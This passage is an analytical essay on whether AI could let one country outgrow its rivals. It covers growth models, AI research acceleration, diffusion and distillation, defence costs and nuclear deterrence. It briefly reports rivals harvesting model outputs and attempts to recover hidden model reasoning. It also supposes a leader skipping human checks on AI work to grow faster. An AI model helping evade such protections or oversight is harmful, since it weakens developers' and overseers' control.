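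Both economies in the example have the same *k*, so the advantage goes to the larger one, which may not be the one with better AI. The American economy is larger than China's at market exchange rates but smaller after adjusting for local prices. A lead in AI helps a country if it raises its *k* or lets it start accelerating sooner.

### What a country needs in order to pull away

Countries that trade extensively grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries formed a trading bloc, the bloc would be three times as large and the United States would fall behind. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. He thinks the United States might also reach it alone, because Britain's share of world output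 rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If AI raised the ratio of American output to everyone else's eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of the total.

A leader that needs allies to reach half of world output has to persuade them to join. They may hesitate because part of the bloc could later exclude and outgrow them. Davidson gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from later doing the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might reassure the allies. A single country with more than half of world output would not have this problem, because its government could stop one part from breaking away.

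No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips depends on firms in many countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chip-making machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade cutting every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output and, he argues, could recover quickly because its economy would by then be growing so fast. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or use its ability to stop trading to get better terms.

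How quickly the leader would recover depends on when it breaks off trade. In the example above, breaking off trade in year 10 would cut its output from 4 to 1.33, and at the growth rates in the equation it would need 20 years to get back to 4. Doing so in year 19 would cut its output from 40 to 13.3, and it would recover in two years. A leader that cuts off trade early, to stop others copying its technology, would therefore take much longer to recover. Davidson considers such copying the most convincing objection to his argument.

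His second argument concerns space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could grow enormously. If a country with 60 per cent of world output took 60 per cent of the resources in space, its share would not change. It would gain on the others only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it could. But space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader has 90 per cent of world output when its technology reaches the limits of what is possible and its growth stops. The others could eventually catch up on Earth, but not if the leader had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system.

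Taking resources in space would be less peaceful than growing at home. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and China have joined, forbids states from claiming territory there. Other countries that saw what was at stake might try to get there first or to stop the leader's launches.

### Why growth may stay slow

Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much, partly because an economy depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs nurses. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". In their model, the scarcest task caps total output even if machines make every other task free.

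Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, and its total output is 1 divided by the sum of 1/*y* across them, where *y* is the amount of each task performed. (This is a version of their formula in which extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another.) Unlimited output from one task then raises the total by only 11 per cent. Unlimited output from five tasks doubles it, and from nine multiplies it by ten. The limit on total output disappears only when machines do the tenth task as well. Moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks would raise these figures but not remove the limit.

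Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data and found that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. But automation has worked slowly, and if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but not until around 2060. These results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks each industry had automated, a step they call "heroic".

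Other models allow for faster growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that collecting more data or building more machines alone gives only limited growth, but doing both can produce runaway growth.

How fast the leader can grow depends largely on whether people must still do some essential task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the last such task will be checking the AI's work. Even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the remaining human oversight would hold growth back. A leader willing to skip the checks might grow faster, but would risk serious mistakes.

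Machines and power stations also take time to build. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories could overtake the rest of the world in nine months if that stock doubled every month. He expected it to double about once a year at first, and at that rate overtaking would take nine years, though he now thinks faster doubling is more plausible.

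Electricity may favour the country that is behind in AI. China generates twice as much as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Local protests have also held back the United States, stopping at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

A country can also lead in building AI but be slow to use it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Microsoft study in which the United States came 24th for the share of people using generative AI, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7 per cent used AI significantly and 27 per cent did not use it at all. The firms most often blamed a lack of AI skills.

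### What AI has added to growth so far

In January 2026 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a paper by the Council of Economic Advisers that compares AI to the industrial revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The council works for the president, and the paper ends by promoting his policies. Its survey of other people's estimates is still useful because it shows how much they differ. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7 per cent worldwide, and Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimate 20 to 45 per cent for the United States.

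Suppose only the leader made these gains and it started with twice the rival's output. After ten years, the leader's output would be about 2.03 times the rival's at the top of Acemoglu's range, 2.14 times with Goldman Sachs's figure and 2.9 times at the top of Aldasoro's range. The last is close to the ratio of 3 in the superexponential example, so the two approaches give similar results for the first decade. If the rival adopted AI equally well, the ratio would stay at 2.

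All these estimates assume that AI only partly replaces people. The council cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI can do every human task and the economy grows by at least 45 per cent a year, doubling in less than two years. The council mostly leaves that case aside, although a growth lead would matter most there.

The council also reports that AI-related investment raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and suggests that this rules out the lowest estimates. That conclusion is doubtful, because spending on a data centre counts towards output during construction, whether or not the finished centre makes anyone more productive.

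There is little direct evidence that AI has raised productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that the effects of generative AI had not really begun to appear. But new technology often takes decades to raise productivity. Much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s, so weak figures in 2026 are poor evidence of how much AI will raise productivity by the 2040s.

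### Faster AI research without a faster economy

AI research may speed up long before the economy does. Cunningham and colleagues studied whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the numbers of researchers and chips stayed fixed. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the return to research effort, *b* is how much research effort rises as models become more capable, and *c* is how much more capable models become as algorithms improve. The team puts *a* at roughly 1 and *c* at about 6.5, so *b* has to exceed about 0.15. In practice, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, would have to raise research effort by 15 per cent.

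Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which brings the product to about 0.6. By this rough estimate, the acceleration cannot yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

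Two members of METR's team say in a 2026 note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration in AI progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that if AI did all the research and recent returns held up, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that progress would slow again if some essential research task still needed people.

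Even a rapid acceleration in AI research might not reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving code, from the broad ones that raise output. AI could advance very quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, while work such as construction and nursing changes slowly. The leader might then be far ahead in cyberattack or codebreaking, but its economy might still grow hardly any faster than its rival's.

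In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay its benefits, because damage to one link can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software could still disable a financial system. Faster growth, which no defence can stop, may therefore be one of the slowest gains to arrive, so a rival has good reason to deal first with the threats it can defend against.

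### Being overtaken and being harmed

Faster growth benefits the leader even if it never uses its wealth against anyone. Its citizens live better, its laboratories can afford more experiments, and its government can offer other countries more aid and a larger market. In trade talks, it can refuse a bad deal more easily than a smaller partner can. It can also buy more weapons, although greater wealth does not automatically give it power over a rival.

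The rival may lose nothing in absolute terms. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that the European Union's share of world output fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025, while Europeans became much richer. In the worked example, the rival's share of the two countries' combined output falls from a third to less than 5 per cent by year 19, though its own output nearly doubles. If the two countries still trade, the rival may also get cheaper goods and new medicines from the leader's inventions.

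The rival is worse off when both countries want something in fixed supply. Suppose each spends the same fraction of its output on a scarce mineral. The rival can buy a third of the supply at the start but less than 5 per cent in year 19, even though it is richer by then. It could also lose scientists if the leader can offer them many times the salary and better laboratories. The rival can limit these losses by stockpiling minerals and signing long-term contracts while it can still afford to compete.

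## Diffusion as the answer to a growth lead

A rival that cannot stop the leader from growing may still copy what makes it grow. Economists call the spread of a technology from its developers to others *diffusion*. The leader pays for every failed experiment behind a discovery, while the rival can start from the version that worked. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by copying in this way. In the Forethought essay on how one country could outgrow the rest, Tom Davidson concludes that the leader would need a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent such copying.

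### How a rival catches up

| Channel | What the rival does | How the leader can narrow it | What that costs the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Reads papers and announcements | Keep results secret | Its own researchers learn less from each other |
| Open-weight models | Downloads and adapts them | Stop publishing weights | Users may turn to the rival's free models |
| Training on another model's outputs | Collects answers and trains its own model on them | Hide the model's reasoning, block suspicious accounts | Honest customers see less |
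| Purchased services | Rents AI models or computing power | Ban sales, check who the customers are | Lost revenue |
| Hired staff | Recruits people who know the methods | Pay more, restrict visas and job moves | Fewer foreign researchers |
| Reverse engineering | Buys a product and takes it apart | Sell the service but keep the machine | Lost exports |
| Theft | Takes secrets through spies or intruders | Tighter security and vetting | Slower, more expensive work |

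A research announcement can help a rival even when it leaves out the details. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph showing that it did better when given more computing power to think. This told other laboratories that the idea worked, and Davidson believes that knowing this made similar systems much easier to build.

A rival that knows what works still has a lot to do. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while better-equipped companies moved further ahead. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has evidently not spared them most of the trial and error.

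Engineers carry knowledge that nobody has written down, but so far more of it seems to have gone to the United States than to China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. If the United States refused visas to keep this knowledge from reaching China, it would hurt its own laboratories, because more than a third of its top AI researchers are of Chinese origin.

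A machine can take far longer to copy than software. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of the company's most advanced type of chip-making machine by reverse-engineering it. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

A rival can steal anything from a chip design to the weights of a finished model. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but the rival needs many chips to run them and does not learn from them how to build the next model.

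### What the leader has closed so far

American AI companies are now working hard to stop *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, and in September it accused Alibaba alone of collecting 151 million. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

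Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both companies were measuring their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see which files an AI agent edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can learn from those actions without seeing the reasoning.

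According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation halves this lead. The remaining six and a half months match the gap that 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports from dozens of tests. This gives the estimate some support, but there is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps, and following the leader has other benefits. For example, a laboratory that waits a few months can buy the same specialised training data much more cheaply.

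Chips are the other main target. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that American export controls are a burden but not an absolute barrier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. Those companies have also rented American chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals in late 2026. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases as a result. The region's data centres now have computing power they cannot rent out, and DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

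The leader can also delay or restrict the release of new models. If distillation moves Chinese laboratories forward by six months, and American ones hold each model back six months longer, the Chinese laboratories lose six months of new material to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects such delays to preserve the American lead, or even widen it. In 2026 an American export control temporarily kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off every market, including the American one. A company whose income depends on selling its newest model can't accept many such delays.

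Anthropic thinks closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies these measures would hold back, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Whether even a two-year delay is long enough to matter depends on how fast the leader is growing.

### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from an average of three months over the previous three years. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's capabilities index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini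 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier.

Even six months may be an underestimate. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen, and that the leading American companies do not always release their best models.

The gap between the United States and China looks larger. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two. CAISI is an American government body, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were not public. ChinaTalk puts the gap at six to seven months and suggests adding two for models that American companies have not released. Tom's Hardware reports that restrictions on chips and distillation could widen the gap to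 nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber tasks.

Some reports suggest a much closer race. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent. Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Stanford University. Such a percentage depends heavily on which test is used. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent on one mathematics competition, but they scored 44 and 78 per cent on translating software into other programming languages.

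All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. If the leader has been gaining 2 points a month and is 12 points ahead, the rival is six months behind by the first measure. But if the rival gains only 1 point a month, it will need a year to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader, at its current pace, will have gained another 24 points.

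### What a constant lag costs

Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on growth. Take two economies that are identical, except that the rival reaches each level of output some months after the leader. If the lag is *L* and output doubles every *D*, the ratio between them is

leader's output ÷ rival's output = 2^(*L*/*D*)

If output grows 3 per cent a year, it doubles about every 23 years, so a four-month lag hardly matters. If output doubles every month, the leader's output doubles four times before the rival reaches the level where the leader started.

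| Lag | 3% growth a year | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Leader 1% larger | 26% larger | 16 times as large |
| 7 months | 1.7% larger | 50% larger | 128 times as large |
| 12 months | 3% larger | Twice as large | 4,096 times as large |

If output doubled every month, the rival would have to copy everything within about ten days to hold the gap at 26 per cent. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast, but if one did, diffusion at today's pace would not protect a rival.

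The table probably makes the follower's position look better than it is, because the lags measured so far are for AI models. The follower also has to copy the robots, factories and power stations that turn a model into output, and the example of chip-making machines suggests that some of these take years to copy.

### Ding's argument for adoption over invention

At ordinary growth rates, how widely a country uses AI may matter more than whether it gets each model first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology such as electricity changes the balance of power mainly through decades of adoption across a country's whole economy. In his view, the countries that gain most have many ordinary engineers who can put the technology to work.

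Ding's cases include the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. It became the leading industrial economy even though Germany led the world in chemistry and German companies made nearly nine-tenths of all synthetic dyes on the eve of the First World War. Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools, which American factories used to make interchangeable parts for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Methods could spread from one factory to others because American colleges trained many mechanical engineers and the industry agreed on standard screw sizes.

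A rival with older, weaker AI could gain more than the leader by using it more widely. For example, if the leader's AI doubles output in the tenth of its economy that uses it well, the leader's total output rises by 10 per cent. If the rival's AI raises output by only 50 per cent, but does so in 40 per cent of its economy, the rival's total output rises by 20 per cent.

AI still has plenty of room to spread. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Microsoft study that ranked the United States 24th found that about 16.3 per cent of people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1 per cent in the first half. Chan told a committee of the US Congress that China's policymakers are less interested in human-level AI than in spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and government. That is a plan, however, and Qian warns that people often mistake China's stated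 ambitions for achievements.

For much everyday work, an older or cheaper model is good enough. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a test in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash already run Chinese models on local servers. The leader's economy can therefore benefit from the follower's models, unless the leader's government bans them, as the Trump administration might.

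Ding's argument fits the present better than an economy that AI runs by itself. Factories needed trained people to adopt machine tools, but an AI that can install itself and do the whole job would require far fewer trained people. Wider adoption also makes up for less lag as growth speeds up. Doubling a rival's output through wider use of AI would make up for 23 years of lag at 3 per cent annual growth, but only one month if output doubled monthly.

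### Whether an automated laboratory would leak

Davidson expects a lot of diffusion even if the United States has far better AI than anyone else, because AI's mental work is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In his example, American AI systems tell workers in existing German factories how to build advanced robots. If several AI companies compete for such contracts, the German firms may keep much of the profit. The robots would then be in Germany and would build the next generation there. An American ban on selling AI abroad would cost the companies a lot of revenue and might drive their customers to Chinese competitors.

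He thinks a government would find this hard to stop, because its companies would keep looking for buyers. A small group that had seized power might succeed, because it could use obedient AI systems to control the economy. An alliance of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states might also succeed, and the current chip controls are already a step in that direction.

A critic in the online discussion of Davidson's essay replied that a laboratory run entirely by AI would leak far less. Spies and recruiters depend on people who know secrets, and in such a laboratory no person would know them. The critic also thought that stopping AI systems from leaking would be much easier than silencing a whole industry.

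Davidson agreed that there would be less spying, but thought spying accounted for only a small part of diffusion and that selling and publishing mattered more. This seems right for most products. Even if a laboratory keeps a new robot's design secret, customers can examine the robot once they buy it.

The same critic argued more persuasively that reverse engineering could be too slow, because people do it at human pace. If the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than before, the leader makes another 17 years of progress at the old rate in the two months a rival needs to understand a new machine. Davidson answered that the rival could also use AI to copy, and that copying should be easier than inventing. But the rival's AI would be behind too. He estimated that during a rapid acceleration, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four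 times as fast. He accepted that copying could then be too slow.

Davidson expects improvements in AI software to slow down eventually, which would let other countries catch up in AI while the leader was still building factories. The critic still disagrees on this point, and expects the leader to have built most of the useful factories by then. Diffusion would therefore protect a rival best if software improved quickly but physical industry took years to follow, as evidence on factories and power stations suggests it would. It would protect the rival much less if robots could double in number every few weeks.

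### Other answers to a growth lead

If diffusion is too slow, a rival could still join a bloc, withhold something the leader needs, negotiate for access or resort to sabotage. Joining a bloc is another way of catching up, withholding supplies is economic pressure, access depends on an agreement, and sabotage is an attack. None of these counts as defence under the route test, and neither does diffusion.

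Davidson calculates that a trading bloc of all the other countries could outgrow the United States, but the calculation assumes that everyone gets the new AI at the same time. The bloc starts with three times the leader's output. If the leader's output doubled every year while the bloc's grew by 3 per cent a year, the leader would overtake the bloc in less than two years. The bloc therefore needs either diffusion or a frontier model of its own.

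Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, estimates that a coalition of middle powers could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. Europe, Canada, Japan and others could afford that together, but he doubts that any finance ministry would agree to it now. Aiming to stay four months behind the frontier would not help much. The coalition would spend nearly as much for a worse model if it worked independently. If it relied on copying, the leader could reveal less for it to copy.

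Control of a scarce input gives a country more bargaining power than its size would suggest. ASML could refuse bad terms from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. That threat works only if the runner-up is close behind, so it too depends partly on diffusion. It is also available only to states that control such an input. In a contest between the United States and China, lithography machines are mostly a source of leverage against China, which can bargain with critical minerals instead.

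The leader may try to get around a supplier by buying the company, hiring its engineers or taking its designs. Stopping this is defence in the strict sense, because the supplier and its government control access to all three. Davidson thinks companies such as ASML already protect themselves fairly well, since much of their knowledge is on offline machines or in their employees' heads. Such defences help the supplier keep its bargaining power, but the leader can still look for a substitute.

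Negotiated sharing suits the leader's friends better than its rivals. Leicht suggests that a middle power could host a large data centre in return for a guarantee that its businesses get new models when American ones do. He prefers such deals to be made with AI companies rather than the US government, which might add unrelated demands, as when it brought up food safety standards in technology talks with Britain. But a company's promise is not very secure, since the US government can still forbid the sale. An ally that stops cooperating also loses its access, so sharing may make it more dependent on the leader.

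Sabotage could slow the leader while the rival catches up, and MAIM would make it a standing threat. The rival needs neither the leader's consent nor a place in the leader's supply chain to carry it out. But sabotage does not raise the rival's own output, and it carries a risk of war that copying a published method does not.

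## How long defence holds as the gap widens, and what it changes for both states

A leader whose economy grows faster than its rival's can spend more each year on the attacks the rival is trying to block, so a defence that works today may fail later simply because the leader can afford more of the same weapons.

### When a bigger budget beats a cheap defence

Suppose that the rival can cancel a dollar of attack by spending ten cents, and that both states spend the same share of their income on the contest. (This is the cost-exchange ratio from the rival's side, as when a $1 million missile offsets a $10 million interceptor.) The defence then holds until the leader's economy is ten times as large as the rival's. In general,

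years until defence fails = *D* × log₂(1 / *cR*)

where *c* is the cost in dollars of cancelling a dollar of attack, *R* is the leader's income divided by the rival's at the start, and *D* is the number of years in which that ratio doubles. The table starts from a ratio of 1.5.

| Cost of cancelling $1 of attack | Ratio at which defence fails | Ratio doubles every two years | Ratio doubles every six months |
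|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 100 | 12.1 years | 3 years |
| 10 cents | 10 | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 50 cents | 2 | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| $1 | 1 | Already failed | Already failed |

If automation made the attack ten times cheaper but did not change the rival's costs, the rival would drop from the second row to the last. It can move up the table by finding a cheaper defence or spending a larger share of its income. Halving the cost or doubling the share gives it exactly one more doubling time, which is two years in the slower case and six months in the faster one.

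Such improvements add even less time if growth speeds up. In the earlier example of superexponential growth, where the leader starts twice as large, a defence that costs 20 cents per dollar of attack fails after 15 years. Cutting the cost to 10 cents adds almost three years, but cutting it again to 5 cents adds only 14 months.

The model assumes that both sides' equipment lasts only a year. If everything lasted, both sides started with nothing and the rival's income stayed constant, the ten-cent defence would hold for about 8.8 years instead of 5.5, because the rival's early purchases would still count. The model also leaves out the leader's ability to choose where to attack, which shortens the defence. A rival that has to prepare separately for five kinds of attack, at ten cents each, pays 50 cents per dollar and can hold out for ten months. Real defences also tend to weaken gradually, whereas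 the model assumes they work perfectly until the day they fail.

The model's weakest assumption is that the cost of defence stays fixed, since a lead in AI may make attacks cheaper and the rival's own AI could make defence cheaper. The model is therefore more useful for showing how much depends on these costs than for predicting how long defence will hold.

### Defences that a bigger budget cannot overwhelm

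A rival can maintain some defences without keeping up with the leader's spending. A one-time pad stays unbreakable, at the same cost to the rival, however many computers the leader buys. A correct proof that a program meets its specification remains correct as the leader grows richer, and a chlorine pump too small to deliver a poisonous dose still cannot deliver one.

Seawater gives submarines a similar advantage against laser satellites. If water removes 60 per cent of the light every 30 metres, a leader that makes its laser ten times as powerful can detect submarines only about 38 metres deeper. A submarine can cancel that gain by diving a little further.

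A rival needs more decoys, attack drones, repair crews and missile silos as the leader sends more weapons. A rival that expects to be outspent should therefore first fund defences that it has to buy only once, such as one-time pads and software proven secure. A richer leader can still attack these defences by offering larger bribes to the courier who carries the pad, or by looking for a flaw in the hardware that the software's proof assumes is sound.

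Nuclear retaliation falls in between. As the leader's income grows, the rival may need more missiles to be sure of reaching the cities it threatens, though it does not need to threaten more cities.

### Whether deterrents only buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons will protect a state only while it uses the time they provide to build something better. New weapons repeatedly upset the nuclear balance during the Cold War, but slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If the United States had possessed a complete force of long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. The essay predicts that AI will produce leaps of that size by automating military research.

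The essay considers three ways the leading state could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could destroy the rival's weapons or cut them off from command, intercept the ones that survive, or persuade the rival's leaders not to use them. The essay doubts that a first strike or a missile shield would work alone. Even the American government's optimistic estimate was that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years, long enough for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the work. But a strike that destroyed most of the weapons and confused the rival's command for a few hours might leave few enough for a shield to stop.

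Persuasion would work more slowly. The leader would make a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, while its AI convinced the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. The essay argues that this could work on officials who have no AI of their own to consult, but that officials with good AI advisers would probably resist. They would trust those advisers more than the leader's AI, and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

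A rival's prospects therefore depend on whether it has an AI industry. China can use each year that its missiles protect it to automate its factories and improve its forces, which keeps the success of a first strike uncertain for another year. It can repeat this until innovation slows down. Russia has far more warheads but, according to the essay, almost no ability to compete in AI. If self-replicating factories multiplied the American and Chinese economies, Russia would lose all its influence except the threat of nuclear war. The essay predicts that Russia will be outgrown and outlasted, as the Soviet Union was.

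A state can fall far behind a rival without being conquered. The Soviet Union collapsed for many internal reasons, and no foreign army took Moscow. Its successors controlled its nuclear weapons until they chose what to do with them. North Korea has fallen much further behind. The Bank of Korea estimates that its national income in 2023 was about a sixtieth of South Korea's, yet the same family still rules it. A threat to destroy several cities, even one that never grows, may protect a government for a very long time if the weapons survive.

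North Korea also shows the limits of that reply. It relies heavily on trade with China, including for food, which gives Beijing influence that nuclear weapons do not remove. The essay is convincing that a backward state loses influence, but less convincing that it loses independence. Its case is strongest if military technology keeps advancing for decades, because nuclear weapons may then become vulnerable.

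The lead a state needs before it attacks also depends on the losses it will accept. In the discussion below the essay, its author argues that a democracy would attack only if it could win with almost no losses, because it cares about its citizens' lives. A government that cared less about casualties could attack with a smaller lead. Automation might make that attitude more common, because a state with automated factories has less practical need to protect its people.

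### When a relative loss becomes a real one

Political scientists have long debated whether a state like the rival should fear being outgrown. Realists, who expect states to fear one another, hold that each state worries about gaining less than others do. Kenneth Waltz, in a passage quoted by the Open University, argued that even large gains for both sides will not make states cooperate if each fears how the other will use its share. Liberals reply that states care mainly about how much they gain themselves.

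In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1991) used a simple game to show that the same state can behave in either way, depending on its situation. If a neighbour can benefit from using force, a state that gains less than that neighbour today may lose outright later, when the stronger neighbour attacks or threatens to. If war would do the neighbour more harm than good, it cannot exploit its extra strength, and the state still benefits from the smaller gain.

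Suppose the leader and the rival each hold half of something worth 100, such as a disputed sea. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would lose 10 in the fighting. With an even chance of winning, the leader expects 40 from a war (50 − 10), which is less than the 50 it already has. Then the two states sign a trade agreement. The rival gains 4, but the leader gains much more and its chance of winning a war rises to 70 per cent. The leader now expects 60 from a war (70 − 10), so it can demand a share of the sea worth 60. The rival would then lose 10 of its share, which is more than the 4 it gained from trade.

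If the rival's defences raise the leader's cost of war from 10 to 30, the leader expects only 40 from war even with its better chance of winning, so the rival can safely keep its half and the extra 4. The leader would need more than an 80 per cent chance of winning before war left it better off. Partial denial therefore lets the rival tolerate a good deal of unequal growth, but not an unlimited amount.

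Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, objects that a disputed good is always relative, because more for one state means less for the other. The benefits that follow an agreement are a separate dividend. In the example, the sea is the disputed good and the rival's 4 is a dividend. Miller also notes that Powell later tried to explain a state's concern with relative gains, partly by whether technology favours attack or defence. Better defences can therefore change how threatening the leader's growth is, even though they don't slow it.

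### Whether the leader still races

Denial gives the leader less to win by racing, but the leader still has an incentive to grow, because growth benefits it whether or not it can break into a foreign ministry. Delaney points out that even a leader able to overpower China might prefer not to, because a confrontation would divert resources from explosive growth and sacrifice trade.

Denial could still make the leader more careful. Suppose the leader would gain 100 by winning the race and lose 1,000 in a disaster, such as losing control of its AI. It should then accept up to about a 9 per cent chance of disaster. In the invented scores used earlier, defence reduced the value of winning from 100 to 57.5, which lowers the acceptable chance to about 5 per cent. This helps only if the leader recognises that winning is now worth less, and the companies doing the research may be racing for profits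 that the rival's defences do not affect.

The leader may also race because it fears falling behind. Its own defences can weaken that motive, since a state that would survive falling behind has less reason to cut corners to stay ahead. But if growth pays for ever larger attacks, even a leader that races only to get rich will alarm its rival.

### Whether the rival still wants to strike early

A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, shows that this can happen even when both sides know each other's strength perfectly, because the state growing stronger cannot bind itself to remain generous.

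Suppose the disputed sea is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and the chances are even. Each side then expects 40 from fighting now. If the rival waits, the leader's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent and the value of war to the leader rises to 70. The leader will then accept no less than 70, so it cannot credibly promise the rival more than 30. (This assumes that nearly all of the sea's value lies in the future, so the leader cannot buy peace with a large payment today.) The rival therefore does better to fight now, when it expects 40, than to wait for at most 30.

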